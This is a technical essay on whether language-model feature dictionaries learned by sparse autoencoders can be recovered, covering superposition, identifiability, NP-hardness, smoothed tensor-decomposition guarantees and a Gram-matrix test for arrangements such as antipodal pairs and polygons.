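# Whether language-model feature dictionaries behave like smoothed or worst-case instances

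## Features as directions and the problem of recovering them

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of one) as an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use in their computations. Interpretability research tries to work out what these vectors represent. Much of it starts from the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of a few directions, each standing for a property of the input, such as being written in French. The usual tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions.

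Finding the right directions with an SAE is an instance of dictionary learning, an older mathematical problem that is intractable for some sets of directions and easy for others. Smoothed analysis gives some of the most general guarantees for the case where directions outnumber dimensions. Its theorems start with an arbitrary set of directions and add a small random shift, which removes exact coincidences. Researchers find many regularities among the directions in trained models, including opposite pairs, near-duplicates and circles, so it is unclear whether the guarantees apply to them.

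### The linear model and superposition

Write x for an activation with n entries. The linear model is

x = Dz + noise.

The dictionary D is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and each column, or atom, is a feature direction of length one. The code z is a vector of m coefficients, most of them zero. The atoms with non-zero coefficients form the support, and a code with at most k non-zero coefficients is k-sparse. The noise term is whatever the sum leaves out.

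*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the account of features as directions that most later work uses. The paper supports it with empirical evidence, for example that the word-embedding vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It also argues from architecture that because neural networks consist largely of linear maps, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is a direction.

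An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but exponentially many that are almost orthogonal. In superposition, a model uses these almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so D is overcomplete (m > n). This causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly along every direction that overlaps with its own. If features are rarely active, they rarely interfere, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the remaining interference. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks, where the feature directions formed regular polygons and polytopes.

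Three unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another, are enough to see the mechanism:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

The code z = (0, 2, 0) has one active entry and gives the activation x = 2d₂ = (−1, 1.732). The inner products of x with the three atoms are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the original code. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that this method works at every amplitude. They also point out where it fails. The three atoms sum to zero, so an input that activates all three equally gives x = 0, as does an input that activates none, and no decoder can tell the two apart. For the same reason, (1, 3, 1) produces the same x as (0, 2, 0). The only reason to prefer (0, 2, 0) is the prior knowledge that codes are sparse.

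### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE learns both the dictionary and a way of computing codes from activations. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a bias. A sparsifying nonlinearity then sets most of the results to zero, giving the code z. Finally, a linear decoder forms the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b. Each entry of z, together with its encoder and decoder directions, is called a latent.

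The nonlinearity and the loss come in two common versions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes out the older one. The nonlinearity is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the (non-negative) coefficients. The atoms must have unit length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking the codes and stretching the atoms. The other version, the TopK SAE, keeps the k largest entries and discards the rest, so its loss needs only the reconstruction error.

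With the encoder matrix equal to the transpose of D and no bias, a ReLU encoder performs the same readout as in the three-vector example. But in general, one linear map and one nonlinearity are a weak substitute for solving the sparse coding problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a 2010 result by Gregor and LeCun, who needed a specialised recurrent network to predict sparse codes well, even with a fixed dictionary and the correct codes as training targets. Dorrell therefore distinguishes the best solution of the dictionary learning objective from the solution that a standard SAE reaches. A theorem about the best solution need not hold for the SAE's solution.

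### Why second moments are not enough

The obvious statistical approach to finding D, using variances and correlations as principal component analysis does, can fail. Suppose each input activates exactly one of the three vectors above, with equal probability and coefficient 1. The average of x is zero and the average of xxᵀ is half the identity matrix, so the data have the same variance in every direction of the plane. Rotating the triangle, or replacing it with a square or regular pentagon of unit vectors, leaves both averages unchanged, so they don't determine the atoms' directions or even how many atoms there are.

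If the coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the second moments depend on D only through DDᵀ. This matrix is the same for D and DO, where O is any rotation of the m coefficients, so second moments cannot distinguish the two. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, describes this as the rotation problem familiar from factor analysis. Similarly, *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) notes that a purely linear autoencoder trained on reconstruction recovers the main subspace of the data but leaves the individual directions within it undetermined. Eigenvectors cannot recover an overcomplete D either, because a symmetric n × n matrix supplies at most n orthogonal directions, and D has more than n directions, which overlap.

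For the triangle, third moments carry the missing information. Along a direction at angle θ from d₁, the average cube of the projection is ¼ cos 3θ, which peaks only at the three atoms. The square's atoms form two opposite pairs, so its third moment vanishes and its orientation first shows in the fourth. In n dimensions the third moment is a tensor, a three-way array of numbers, and under suitable conditions it is a weighted sum of terms d ⊗ d ⊗ d, one per atom. Vijayaraghavan recounts the classical result, published by Harshman in 1970, that this decomposition is unique up to order if the atoms are linearly independent. The proof also gives an efficient algorithm. Linear independence requires m ≤ n, but in superposition m > n. The smoothed theorems handle this case by using higher-order tensors.

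### Coding, identifiability and efficient learning

Discussions of SAEs often run together three problems that have different answers.

Sparse coding is the problem of finding the code behind a given x when D is known. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So the code is unique if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The standard measures of a dictionary describe, in different ways, how well it meets this kind of requirement.

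| Measure | Definition | Three vectors at 120° | Computing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms | 0.5 | Easy |
| Spark | Smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent | 3 | NP-hard |
| Kruskal rank | Largest r for which every r atoms are linearly independent (spark minus one) | 2 | NP-hard |
| Restricted isometry property (RIP) | (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every k-sparse z, with δ as small as possible | δ = 0.5 for k = 2; δ = 1 for k = 3 | NP-hard |

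Spark and Kruskal rank detect only exact linear dependence. Two atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, yet noise of length 0.02 can turn one into the other. RIP does detect such near-dependence, as does the smallest singular value of a set of atoms, which is about 0.012 for that pair and falls to zero at exact dependence. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, quote a well-known result: if δ for 2k-sparse codes is below √2 − 1, about 0.414, then basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, recovers every k-sparse code from noiseless data. This condition is sufficient but not necessary: the three vectors fail it for k = 1, with δ = 0.5, although basis pursuit recovers their one-sparse codes.

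Identifiability concerns whether the data determine D. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the condition that makes sparse codes unique also makes the dictionary identifiable. Given sufficiently many varied samples, any dictionary that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes matches the true one, up to the order and scaling of its atoms. One version of the theorem uses k + 1 random codes for every possible support. For 100 atoms with five active at a time, that comes to about 450 million samples, and SAEs usually have thousands of atoms or more. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, and the theorem gives no lower bound. But it does assume that every combination of k atoms appears in the data, which is a strong assumption for language.

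Even when the data determine the dictionary, they may not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary D for which every continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but detect different features in the same sentence.

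The remaining problem is whether an algorithm can find D in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. A proof that D is unique need not provide such an algorithm. Kruskal proved in 1977 that certain third-order tensors have a unique decomposition for ranks up to 3n/2 − 1, but his proof gives no algorithm, and in 2020 Vijayaraghavan still listed an efficient method under Kruskal's conditions as an open problem. SAEs have the opposite problem, because training is fast and always returns some dictionary, whether or not the data determine one.

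### What is NP-hard, and what follows from it

A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that solved every instance of it in polynomial time could be used to solve a huge family of scheduling, routing and logic problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists. Sparse coding with a general D is NP-hard. Tillmann (2014) proved in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that finding the dictionary that represents a set of signals most sparsely is also NP-hard, even when D is square. Under a slightly stronger assumption, no efficient algorithm even comes close to the best achievable sparsity. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, include tensor rank, the smallest number of terms in a decomposition, among many hard tensor problems.

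The proofs show what the hard inputs look like. Tillmann reduces from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Each item becomes a coordinate, and each set becomes an atom with a 1 for every item it contains. The target x is all ones. Any code that reproduces x exactly must use sets that together cover every item, since an uncovered item would leave a zero where x has a one. Conversely, k non-overlapping sets that cover every item give a k-sparse code. The dictionary therefore encodes a set cover problem, and its atoms overlap wherever the sets share items.

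NP-hardness means that no efficient method works on every dictionary unless P = NP, but it doesn't establish that the problem is hard for most dictionaries or for those that arise from training a network. Hillar and Lim caution that NP-hardness is an asymptotic property and should not discourage the search for solutions. For example, Tillmann and Pfetsch note that certain kinds of random matrices satisfy RIP with high probability, and for those dictionaries basis pursuit solves the coding problem, even though it is NP-hard in general.

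The hardness of checking causes more trouble in practice. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the spark or the RIP constant of a matrix is NP-hard, and *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) independently showed the same for RIP. A researcher with a trained SAE can easily compute the coherence of its dictionary, but has no general efficient procedure for confirming that the dictionary meets the stronger conditions.

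### Four kinds of instance

How hard recovery is depends on where D comes from, and four cases are worth keeping apart.

In a worst-case instance, an adversary picks D to defeat the algorithm. The set-cover dictionaries are of this kind.

In a random instance, the atoms are independent random vectors. *Democratic Representations* (2014) notes that if the entries of D are independent draws from continuous distributions, then with probability one every n atoms are linearly independent. Such a dictionary has full spark, the largest spark an overcomplete dictionary can have. Random dictionaries are the easiest to prove theorems about, but they are the least plausible description of a language model, because its features have meanings that relate to one another.

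A smoothed instance lies between the two. An adversary chooses the atoms, and then each atom receives its own small random shift. In Vijayaraghavan's version, the shift is Gaussian with variance ρ²/n in each coordinate, so its typical length is ρ, the perturbation size. At ρ = 0 the instance is worst-case, and as ρ grows the adversary's choice matters less. Any random shift with a continuous distribution, however small, puts the atoms in generic position with probability one, meaning they have no exact algebraic coincidences. The smoothed theorems also show that, with high probability, the relevant sets of vectors stay a measurable distance from linear dependence, which an algorithm needs to tolerate noise.

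Finally, a dictionary can be structured but harmless. Take the discrete Fourier transform matrix of size N, whose entries are evenly spaced points on the complex unit circle, and keep any n of its rows. The N columns form a highly regular dictionary with no randomness. If N is prime, this dictionary has full spark for every choice of rows, by a theorem of Chebotarëv that *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) applies to such dictionaries. If N = 4, keeping the first and third rows gives the columns (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the atoms come in identical pairs and no method can separate them. In *Full Spark Frames*, Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011) value explicit constructions like the prime one because full spark is hard to check in an arbitrary matrix. Full spark still provides no margin against noise, so whether such a dictionary is harmless depends on the noise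 level.

Structure and hardness therefore do not imply each other. The prime Fourier dictionary is highly structured and passes the spark test, while a random dictionary with one atom copied has almost no structure, yet it is impossible to tell which copy was active. Difficulty also depends on sparsity, since the three vectors at 120° are harmless with one active feature and ambiguous with three. Finding a polygon, a circle or a hierarchy among learned directions does not settle whether recovery is possible. That depends on whether the arrangement brings small sets of atoms close to linear dependence, and whether those atoms are ever active on the same inputs or on inputs that a decoder must tell apart.

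## What smoothed analysis proves about overcomplete dictionaries

The smoothed theorems show how to recover the dictionary by decomposing a tensor. If the coefficients are statistically independent, certain higher-order statistics of the activations form a tensor with one term per atom. An efficient algorithm can split this tensor into its terms as long as certain products of the atoms are linearly independent. A small random shift of the atoms makes those products linearly independent, with enough margin to tolerate some noise.

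### From activations to a tensor

In the triangle example, each input activated a single atom, so the third moment was a plain sum over atoms. When several atoms are active at once, the moments also contain cross terms that mix different atoms. Cumulants are moments with the cross terms subtracted. For a variable z with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]².

Write cumₗ for the cumulant of order l. It has two useful properties: the cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its cumulant by cˡ. Now project x = Dz onto any direction u. The projection is Σ zᵢ⟨dᵢ, u⟩, so if the coefficients are independent,

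cumₗ(⟨x, u⟩) = Σ cumₗ(zᵢ) ⟨dᵢ, u⟩ˡ.

Knowing this for every u amounts to knowing the tensor

T = Σ cumₗ(zᵢ) dᵢ ⊗ dᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ dᵢ, with l copies of dᵢ in each term.

A Gaussian variable's cumulants above the second are all zero, so independent Gaussian noise adds nothing to the higher-order cumulants. A Gaussian coefficient would add nothing either, but sparse coefficients are far from Gaussian. If a feature has coefficient 1 with small probability p and 0 otherwise, its low-order cumulants are all close to p. Every feature therefore contributes a term, though a rare feature's term is small.

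Recovering D in this setting is called independent component analysis in signal processing, or underdetermined independent component analysis when m > n. In *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013) gave what they believe is the first polynomial-time algorithm for the underdetermined case with a proven bound on the number of samples. They use derivatives of the logarithm of the data's Fourier transform instead of plain cumulants. For a tensor of order l, the method requires only that every l coefficients be independent. Features of text often violate even this condition, and their dependence brings back the cross terms.

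### Splitting the tensor into its terms

Consider first a third-order tensor T = Σ uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ ⊗ wᵢ, and let U, V and W be the matrices with columns uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ. The algorithm from Harshman's proof, which he credited to Jennrich, finds all three by simultaneous diagonalisation:

1. Draw two random vectors a and b. Add up the slices of T using the entries of a as weights, which gives the matrix M_a = Σ ⟨a, wᵢ⟩ uᵢvᵢᵀ. Do the same with b.
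2. Multiply M_a by the inverse (or pseudoinverse) of M_b. The factor V cancels, and the uᵢ are eigenvectors of the result, with eigenvalues ⟨a, wᵢ⟩/⟨b, wᵢ⟩.
3. Find the vᵢ in the same way from the transposed matrices, and use the eigenvalues to match each vᵢ to its uᵢ.
4. With the uᵢ and vᵢ in hand, T depends linearly on the wᵢ, so solve a linear system for them.

The cancellation in step 2 requires U and V to have full column rank, but W only needs to have no two parallel columns. If w₁ and w₂ were parallel, their eigenvalues would be equal, and any mixture of u₁ and u₂ would also be an eigenvector, so the rotation problem would return for that pair.

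Applied directly to the third cumulant, the algorithm has U = V = D up to scaling, so it cannot handle an overcomplete dictionary.

### Flattening a higher-order tensor

Grouping the slots of the fifth cumulant gets past this limit. The term d ⊗ d ⊗ d ⊗ d ⊗ d becomes (d ⊗ d) ⊗ (d ⊗ d) ⊗ d, a third-order term whose first two vectors have n² entries. This rearranges the tensor's entries without changing their values. U and V are now the Khatri–Rao product D ⊙ D, the matrix with columns dᵢ ⊗ dᵢ, while W is still D. These longer columns can be linearly independent even when the atoms are not.

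The three vectors at 120° show the effect. They sum to zero, so the smallest singular value of D, taken over its three columns, is 0. Their tensor squares are

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0.25, −0.433, −0.433, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.433, 0.433, 0.75).

These are linearly independent, with a smallest singular value of 0.87. Taking a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1) gives the eigenvalues 1, −1.37 and 0.37, which are distinct, so the algorithm recovers all three atoms. The codes remain as ambiguous as before, so dictionary recovery can also succeed where sparse coding fails.

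In the worst case, the number of atoms that flattening can handle grows only linearly with the number of copies of D in each group. If D has Kruskal rank r, then D ⊙ D has Kruskal rank at least 2r − 1 (or m, if that is smaller). Consider a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, plausible sizes for an SAE trained on a small language model. Even if it has full spark, so that r = 2,304, this bound guarantees only 4,607 independent columns for D ⊙ D. Reaching 16,384 takes eight copies of D in each of the first two groups, which requires a tensor of order 17. If we know only that no two atoms are parallel, each further copy of D is guaranteed to add just one to the Kruskal rank, so each group needs 16,383 copies. Goyal and colleagues note that some finite number of copies suffices exactly when no two atoms are parallel, but a tensor of order above 30,000 is impractical.

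For generic vectors the Kruskal rank multiplies, so a fifth-order tensor can handle on the order of n² atoms. Algebraic geometers had already proved this, but they had not supplied a margin against the errors in any tensor estimated from data.

### The smoothed model and its two theorems

Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013), in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*, supplied the margin. They borrowed the framework that Spielman and Teng had devised to explain why some algorithms with bad worst cases do well on realistic inputs. Their model has three stages:

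- An adversary chooses the vectors in every slot of an order-l tensor with m terms.
- Each vector receives its own Gaussian shift of perturbation size ρ. At ρ = 0.1 the shift tilts a unit vector by about six degrees.
- The algorithm receives the tensor built from the shifted vectors, plus an error tensor E, and must recover the shifted vectors.

Smoothed analysis assumes that the dictionary's atoms themselves are randomly shifted, and an analyst cannot add that shift afterwards. Adding Gaussian noise to the activations does not move the atoms. Vijayaraghavan argues that adding random noise to every entry of the tensor is unlikely to make it easy to decompose either, because an efficient method for such tensors would probably give good approximations for worst-case tensors too.

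The central theorem uses robust Kruskal rank, the largest k for which every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. It concerns the Khatri–Rao product of q independently shifted dictionaries, each with m ≤ n^q/2 atoms. With probability at least 1 − exp(−C n^(1/3^q)), where C is a constant, this product has robust Kruskal rank m with τ = (n/ρ)^(3^q). All m columns are then linearly independent, and for fixed q the lower bound on their smallest singular value, 1/τ, shrinks only polynomially as n grows or ρ falls.

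The proof for q = 2 uses the distance from each column to the span of the others. The smallest of these distances is at most √m times the smallest singular value. If every column except one, x ⊗ y, is fixed, the fixed columns span at most n²/2 dimensions, so at least n²/2 dimensions are orthogonal to them. The remaining column is close to their span only if xᵀMy is tiny for every unit-length matrix M in this orthogonal space.

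The n² entries of x ⊗ y are computed from only 2n random numbers, so they are heavily dependent, and standard results on random matrices do not apply. The proof instead constructs about √n matrices M in the orthogonal space whose values xᵀMy are nearly unrelated. The chance that all of these values are tiny then falls exponentially in √n. The argument works for any orthogonal space, and so for any choice the adversary makes. But it requires each atom's shift to be independent of all the others, since otherwise fixing the other columns would also constrain that shift. *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (2024) is a later contribution to the study of random matrices with dependent entries, which is still an active subject.

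The recovery theorem combines this margin with the stability of simultaneous diagonalisation. For a tensor of order l with

m ≤ n^⌊(l−1)/2⌋ / 2

terms, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, the algorithm finds every term to within ε, provided each entry of the error tensor is at most ε(ρ/n)^(3^l). It runs in time n^(C·3^l), again with an unspecified constant C, and succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−C n^(1/3^l)).

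### Why the chance of failure must be tiny

The atoms of a given dictionary are shifted only once. If the shift produces a bad dictionary, Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues remark, "you cannot ask for a new one", whereas a randomised algorithm that fails can draw new random numbers and try again.

An easier proof gives a weaker guarantee. The squared distance of a column from the span of the others is a polynomial in Gaussian variables, and general inequalities limit the probability that such a polynomial is close to zero. This proof might show that the smallest singular value is at least γ except with probability √γ. An algorithm whose running time grows as 1/γ would then exceed T steps with probability up to 1/√T. One dictionary in a thousand could need more than a million steps, and one in a million more than 10¹². That bound alone would not rule out an infinite average running time.

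Goyal and colleagues' own smoothed result is of the weaker kind, with a failure probability that shrinks only polynomially in n. In the 2013 theorem, the failure probability shrinks much faster for large n, and the required margin doesn't depend on that probability. A smoothed guarantee is therefore stronger than a generic guarantee with a margin, because it also bounds the fraction of nearby dictionaries that fall short of the margin.

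### The bound at a realistic size

Take n = 2,304 and m = 16,384 again, with ρ = 0.1. Tensors of order 3 and 4 both have a limit of n/2 = 1,152 atoms, which is less than the dimension of the space. Order 5 is therefore necessary, and its limit of n²/2, about 2.65 million, is far above m.

A fifth-order tensor in 2,304 dimensions has 2,304⁵ entries, about 6.5 × 10¹⁶. At four bytes each, they would fill 260 petabytes. A cumulant tensor is symmetric, so only about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ of its entries are distinct, but these would still fill about two petabytes.

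The condition on the noise is far worse. The theorem tolerates an error in each entry of

ε × (0.1/2,304)^243 ≈ ε × 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁰.

Errors from averaging over N samples shrink like 1/√N, so estimating the tensor this accurately would take on the order of 10²¹²⁰ activations, even for a generous ε. The theorem's bound on the success probability is also nearly uninformative. Since 2,304^(1/243) is about 1.03, the bound is 64 per cent if C = 1, but the theorem does not specify C.

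Much of this absurdity comes from a proof that covers tensors of every order at once. At order 5, each of the two large factors combines only two copies of the dictionary, and the paper has a much better theorem for two copies. In that theorem, τ is a fixed power of n divided by ρ², and the failure probability is at most exp(−√n), which here is exp(−48), or about 10⁻²¹. The main recovery theorem is therefore a poor guide to what the method can tolerate at this size. It does establish that the method runs in polynomial time for any fixed order, which was the open question in 2013.

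### One atom in every slot

The 2013 model uses a separate set of vectors for each slot and shifts each vector independently. In a cumulant of x, the same atom fills all five slots with the same shift, so the theorem does not apply as it stands.

Splitting the coordinates into two halves fixes this. D ⊙ D has one row for every pair of coordinates, and the rows that pair a coordinate from the first half with one from the second form the Khatri–Rao product of the top and bottom halves of D. The Gaussian shifts of the two halves are independent, so the theorem applies to this product. Deleting rows cannot raise the smallest singular value, so the bound also holds for the full matrix. Because each half has only 1,152 dimensions, the limit drops from 2.65 million atoms to about 660,000, which is still far more than 16,384.

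*Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues, 2018) removed this loss. It uses decoupling, a technique for comparing a polynomial in one random vector with a polynomial in several independent ones, and builds on a sharper bound for independent shifts from *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (Anari, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018). It proves that the matrix with columns dᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ dᵢ (q copies) has a smallest singular value of at least a constant times (ρ/n)^q/√m. This holds for almost as many atoms as the space of symmetric tensors has dimensions, about 2.66 million here, with a failure probability exponentially small in n. Smoothed analysis therefore covers the symmetric tensors that dictionary learning produces.

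The exponent of n/ρ in the singular-value bound fell from 3^q to q. Vijayaraghavan states the corresponding recovery theorem for independent slots, where the tolerated error is ε divided by a power of n/ρ whose exponent is proportional to l. If that exponent were exactly 5 at order 5, the tolerance in the running example would be about 10⁻²² times ε. This is more than a thousand orders of magnitude larger than the earlier figure, but still too small to meet with any number of activations that could be collected in practice.

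The 2018 paper also lowered the tensor order the method needs by generalising FOOBI (fourth-order-only blind identification), which Cardoso proposed in 1991. The algorithm flattens the fourth cumulant into an n² × n² matrix. If the weights are positive, they can be absorbed into the atoms, and the matrix equals UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the vectors dᵢ ⊗ dᵢ. An eigendecomposition yields some H with HHᵀ = UUᵀ, so U = HQ for some unknown rotation Q.

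We can identify the right rotation because each column of U, folded back into an n × n matrix, has rank one. In a rank-one matrix X, X₁₁X₂₂ equals X₁₂X₂₁, and the same relation holds in every other 2 × 2 submatrix. Requiring this of an unknown combination of H's columns gives quadratic equations, which are hard to solve. Cardoso made the equations linear by treating each product of two unknowns as a new unknown. If a second matrix, built from pairs of atoms, also has full column rank, every symmetric matrix that solves the linear system has the columns of Q as eigenvectors. A random solution of this kind almost always has distinct eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors give Q.

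Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues asked in 2013 whether FOOBI could tolerate errors in the tensor. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, proved that a variant of it can, with up to n²/10 smoothed atoms. Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues then proved it for FOOBI itself and extended the method to tensors of order 2q with up to a constant times n^q atoms. Order 4 is now enough for 16,384 atoms, which shrinks the tensor to 2.8 × 10¹³ entries, or 113 terabytes, although the linear system has about 270 million unknowns. The tolerated error is a power of ε divided by a power of the product of two condition numbers. Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues put both exponents at around 8 but expect a more careful proof to lower them. With exponents of 8, the divisor would be 10¹⁶ even if each condition number were only 10.

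All these figures are guarantees against an adversary's worst choice. The order-5 method depends on the smallest singular value of D ⊙ D, which, unlike spark or RIP, is easy to check for a particular dictionary. The inner product of dᵢ ⊗ dᵢ and dⱼ ⊗ dⱼ is the squared cosine similarity of the two atoms, so this singular value is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of DᵀD with every entry squared. With 16,384 atoms, that matrix has 268 million entries, and the computation is routine. In the running example, the 2018 theorem guarantees about 10⁻¹¹ if its constant is 1, whereas a standard random-matrix estimate for 16,384 random atoms gives about 0.9.

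### Sum-of-squares methods and a different bargain

Another family of algorithms needs no random shift. In *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) assume only that the atoms of D have unit length and that the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is at most some constant σ. They do not require low coherence or generic position. If the atoms spread evenly over all directions, σ equals m/n, about 7.1 in the running example. The eigenvalue condition rules out crowding too many atoms into a few directions but allows a few duplicates.

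To see why this is enough, take an even number t and average ⟨x, u⟩^t over the data, as a function of a unit vector u. Under their conditions on the code, the result is close, after scaling, to

P(u) = Σ ⟨dᵢ, u⟩^t.

At an atom, P is at least 1. Suppose instead that the squared cosine between u and every atom is at most 1 − ε. Then

P(u) ≤ (1 − ε)^((t−2)/2) × Σ ⟨dᵢ, u⟩² ≤ (1 − ε)^((t−2)/2) × σ.

For large enough t this is below 1, so P reaches its highest values only near atoms, however the atoms are arranged. With σ = 7.1 and ε = 0.1, the smallest t that works is 40, even ignoring noise. A tensor of order 40 in 2,304 dimensions has about 10¹³⁴ entries.

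Finding the peaks of such a polynomial is hard in general. The sum-of-squares method relaxes the problem by searching over lists of numbers that share one property with the moments of a probability distribution: squares of low-degree polynomials have non-negative averages. Convex optimisation can find such a list, and the argument above still holds because it relies only on squares being non-negative. The algorithm then reweights the list at random until one atom dominates, and recovers that atom as an eigenvector. Barak and colleagues describe the algorithm as efficient only in the theoretical, asymptotic sense.

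The method relies mainly on assumptions about the code rather than the dictionary. After scaling so that E[zᵢ^t] = 1, it requires E[zᵢ^(t/2) zⱼ^(t/2)] to be at most a small number τ for every pair of atoms, where τ is roughly the fraction of atoms active at once. Every product of coefficients in which some coefficient has an odd power, such as z₁z₂ or z₁³z₂, must also average to zero. These conditions permit some dependence between coefficients, but the non-negative codes of an SAE violate the second one. Subtracting one sample from another makes each coefficient symmetric but doesn't remove correlations between features.

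In return, the method handles dense codes. Earlier provable algorithms with comparable assumptions required fewer than about √n active atoms, which is 48 for n = 2,304. Barak and colleagues' algorithm allows a small constant fraction of all atoms to be active and runs in time n^(O(log n)), which Ma and colleagues later reduced to polynomial time. But Novikov and White (2022) point out in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* that these methods run in polynomial time only for a fixed target error, and that even an error shrinking as slowly as 1/log n takes longer than polynomial time. Their own algorithm reaches any accuracy given enough samples, but it requires much stronger assumptions about D.

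| Approach | Condition on D | Condition on the code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulant tensor with smoothed atoms (Goyal and colleagues; Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues) | Any atoms, after a small independent random shift of each | Independent, non-Gaussian coefficients | Any ε, at polynomial cost |
| Sum of squares (Barak and colleagues) | Unit atoms; largest eigenvalue of DᵀD at most σ | Weakly correlated powers; zero averages for products with an odd power | Fixed ε |
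| Reweighted covariance matrices (Novikov and White) | RIP, low coherence, and DDᵀ close to a multiple of the identity | Uniformly random supports; independent, symmetric values | Any ε, given enough samples |

Novikov and White show that random dictionaries meet their conditions with high probability when n is large. Their guarantee allows the number of active atoms to grow like n divided by slightly more than the sixth power of log n. At n = 2,304 that ratio is about 0.01, so we can't tell whether the theorem allows even one active atom without knowing the constants.

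For learned dictionaries, the difference in accuracy may matter more than the difference in computation. Under the sum-of-squares guarantee at ε = 0.1, an atom counts as found if some output vector lies within about 18 degrees of it. Two features 10 degrees apart could share a single output vector, and the theorem would still hold. The cumulant method can separate them, but it tolerates less noise the closer the atoms are to linear dependence after tensoring.

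## Which arrangements of directions break the recovery argument

The cumulant method recovers a dictionary if the tensor powers of its atoms are linearly independent, and it tolerates more noise the further those powers are from linear dependence. Both properties depend only on the angles between atoms, so a table of pairwise cosines is enough to test any arrangement, whether an opposite pair, a polygon or a hierarchy.

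### The Gram-matrix test

Write d^⊗q for the tensor product of q copies of d. The inner product of two tensor products is the product of the inner products of their factors, an identity that Hu and Paouris (2024), in *Small Ball Probabilities for Simple Random Tensors*, set out before using it. For tensor powers it becomes

⟨dᵢ^⊗q, dⱼ^⊗q⟩ = (dᵢ · dⱼ)^q.

These numbers form an m × m Gram matrix, G_q. The test computes s_q, the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of G_q, which extends the order-5 check from squared cosines to any power q. s_q is also the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the tensor powers. A value of 0 means the tensor powers are linearly dependent, and a value of 1, the maximum for unit atoms, means they are orthogonal.

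The q at which independence is needed depends on the tensor. Simultaneous diagonalisation of a cumulant of order 2q + 1 puts q copies of each atom into each of the two large groups, so order 3 needs independence at q = 1, order 5 at q = 2 and order 9 at q = 4. FOOBI, the order-4 method, needs independence at q = 2 and a further condition on pairs of atoms.

Adding atoms to a dictionary can never raise s_q, so one defective group makes the whole dictionary fail. If the atoms fall into mutually orthogonal groups, G_q is block diagonal, and s_q is the smallest of the groups' values. The noiseless algorithm can often still find the atoms outside the defective group, because they usually remain eigenvectors if their tensor powers are independent of each other and of everything the defective group spans. The theorems don't cover this partial recovery, because they require all the columns to be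 independent.

### Arrangements of a few atoms

| Arrangement | s₁ (order 3) | s₂ (order 5) | s₄ (order 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two atoms with cosine 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Three atoms at 120° in a plane | 0 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Regular tetrahedron | 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Two orthogonal children and their normalised sum | 0 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Regular pentagon | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
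| Two orthonormal bases in four dimensions, with cosines ±0.5 between them | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

For two atoms with cosine c, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − |c|^q. Raising q therefore helps any pair that is not exactly parallel or antipodal, but only slowly for near-duplicates. For two atoms one degree apart, s₂ is only 0.017, and reaching 0.1 would take a q of about 66. An antipodal pair has cosine −1, so its two tensor powers lie on one line and s_q is 0 for every q.

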